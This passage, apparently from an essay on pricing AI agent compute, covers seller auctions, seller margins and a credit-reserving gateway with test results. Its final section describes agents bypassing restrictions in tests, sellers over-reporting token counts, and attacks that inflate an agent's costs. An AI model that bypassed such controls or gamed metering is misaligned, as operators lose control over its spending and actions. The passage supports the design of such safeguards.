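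The proposed remedy is an auction in which sellers bid a price and an expected quality for the right to serve the user. The seller offering the most value wins, and the user is guaranteed at least the value of the second-best offer. If both sellers in the example bid their costs, the first wins with little reasoning, and the rival's best offer is worth 50 cents to the user. If the user gets exactly that much, they pay 90 cents, of which the seller keeps 65. The auction removes the waste, but in this example the seller gets the whole benefit and the user is 5 cents worse off than before. Closer competition would leave the user with more.

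### What a flat token price hides

Sellers' costs also depend on the task, which a flat price per token doesn't reflect. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform that grades sellers' answers to find which sellers are good enough, then sends a growing share of queries to the cheapest of them. That seller's payment approaches the cost of the next-cheapest qualified seller, so its margin approaches the difference between their costs.

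In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, this margin varied from 10 to 71 percent, depending on the task and the quality required. These figures measure the cheapest seller's lead over its nearest rival on an experimental platform, not what providers earn today.

A large margin can distort an agent's choices even when its usage is counted correctly. Suppose a seller charges 2 cents for a search that costs the seller 0.6 cents, and the operator passes that price on to the agent. The agent skips its fourth search, which is worth 1 cent, forgoing 0.4 cents of net gain. The operator is still right to post 2 cents, because that is what the search costs the deployment. Only the seller, or competition between sellers, can correct the seller's price.

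### A gateway that reserves credit first

An operator can enforce its own charge by requiring every model and tool call to pass through a gateway. In November 2026, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a gateway that handles each model call in four steps:

1. It adds the number of input tokens to the maximum output allowed and reserves that amount from the agent's balance. If the balance is too small, the call doesn't go ahead.
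2. It makes the call.
3. It deducts the tokens that the call actually used and releases the rest of the reservation.
4. It checks the result and passes it to the agent.

Suppose the balance is 100,000 tokens, and a call has 20,000 input tokens and can produce up to 8,000 output tokens. The gateway reserves 28,000. If the output is 1,500 tokens, the gateway deducts 21,500, leaving a balance of 78,500. No call can use more than its reservation, so total use can't exceed the balance, even when several calls run at once. The agent doesn't need to predict how many tokens it will use. If a gateway instead counts tokens only after each response, calls already in progress can push total use past the balance.

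The balance in this design is an allowance of tokens, but the same steps would work with prepaid money. Prepayment would also protect an operator from outside customers that don't pay their bills.

Each part of a task gets one budget, based on how much similar work normally uses. The agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its identity. If the budget runs out, the agent may be able to draw on a small recovery fund, which the whole task shares and the gateway never refills.

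### What the test found

The researchers ran two models on a benchmark of tasks in areas such as airline bookings, retail and telecom support. They compared the gateway with a setup that split the tasks into the same parts but had no budgets.

| | Tasks solved, no gateway | Tasks solved, gateway | Tokens per task, no gateway | Tokens per task, gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% | 76% | 179,400 | 179,800 |
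| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 86% | 139,300 | 137,400 |

The limits did little harm to ordinary work but hardly reduced token use, because a budget large enough for nearly all normal runs also covers the tokens those runs normally waste.

Outsiders can also make an agent run up costs, and the victim then pays the price. A hard limit at least caps the loss. In the most expensive attack that Chen, Lyu and colleagues simulated, the Qwen agent used 912,800 tokens per task without the gateway and about 211,000 with it. The other two kinds of attack cost much less, even at their highest intensity, and the gateway reduced token use by 22.5 and 5.1 percent.

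Limiting the bill doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. Under one attack at its highest intensity, the agent solved 43 percent of tasks with the gateway and 57 percent without it. With the recovery fund, agents solved 55 to 64 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of attack, compared with 21 to 31 percent without it.

### Ways around the meter

The gateway's guarantee depends on accurate usage records. If an outside seller supplies the model, the gateway may have to rely on that seller's count. The reservation limits any overcharge, but in the earlier example the seller could still report 8,000 output tokens when the model produced 1,500.

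The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't bypass the gateway. Agents have worked around restrictions in tests, as Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), so an operator shouldn't rely on telling an agent to use the gateway. In the design that Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested, the platform holds the credentials, so the agent has no direct access to the models and tools.

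Even a gateway that nobody can bypass may not charge for everything. In this design, tool calls that use no model tokens don't reduce the balance, although the gateway limits their number, duration and result size. This gives an agent a reason to save tokens by using more machine time. Similarly, the agents in *RSI Arena* had no budgetary reason to limit the memory they reserved. An operator that charges for tokens should therefore check whether machine time also needs a price.
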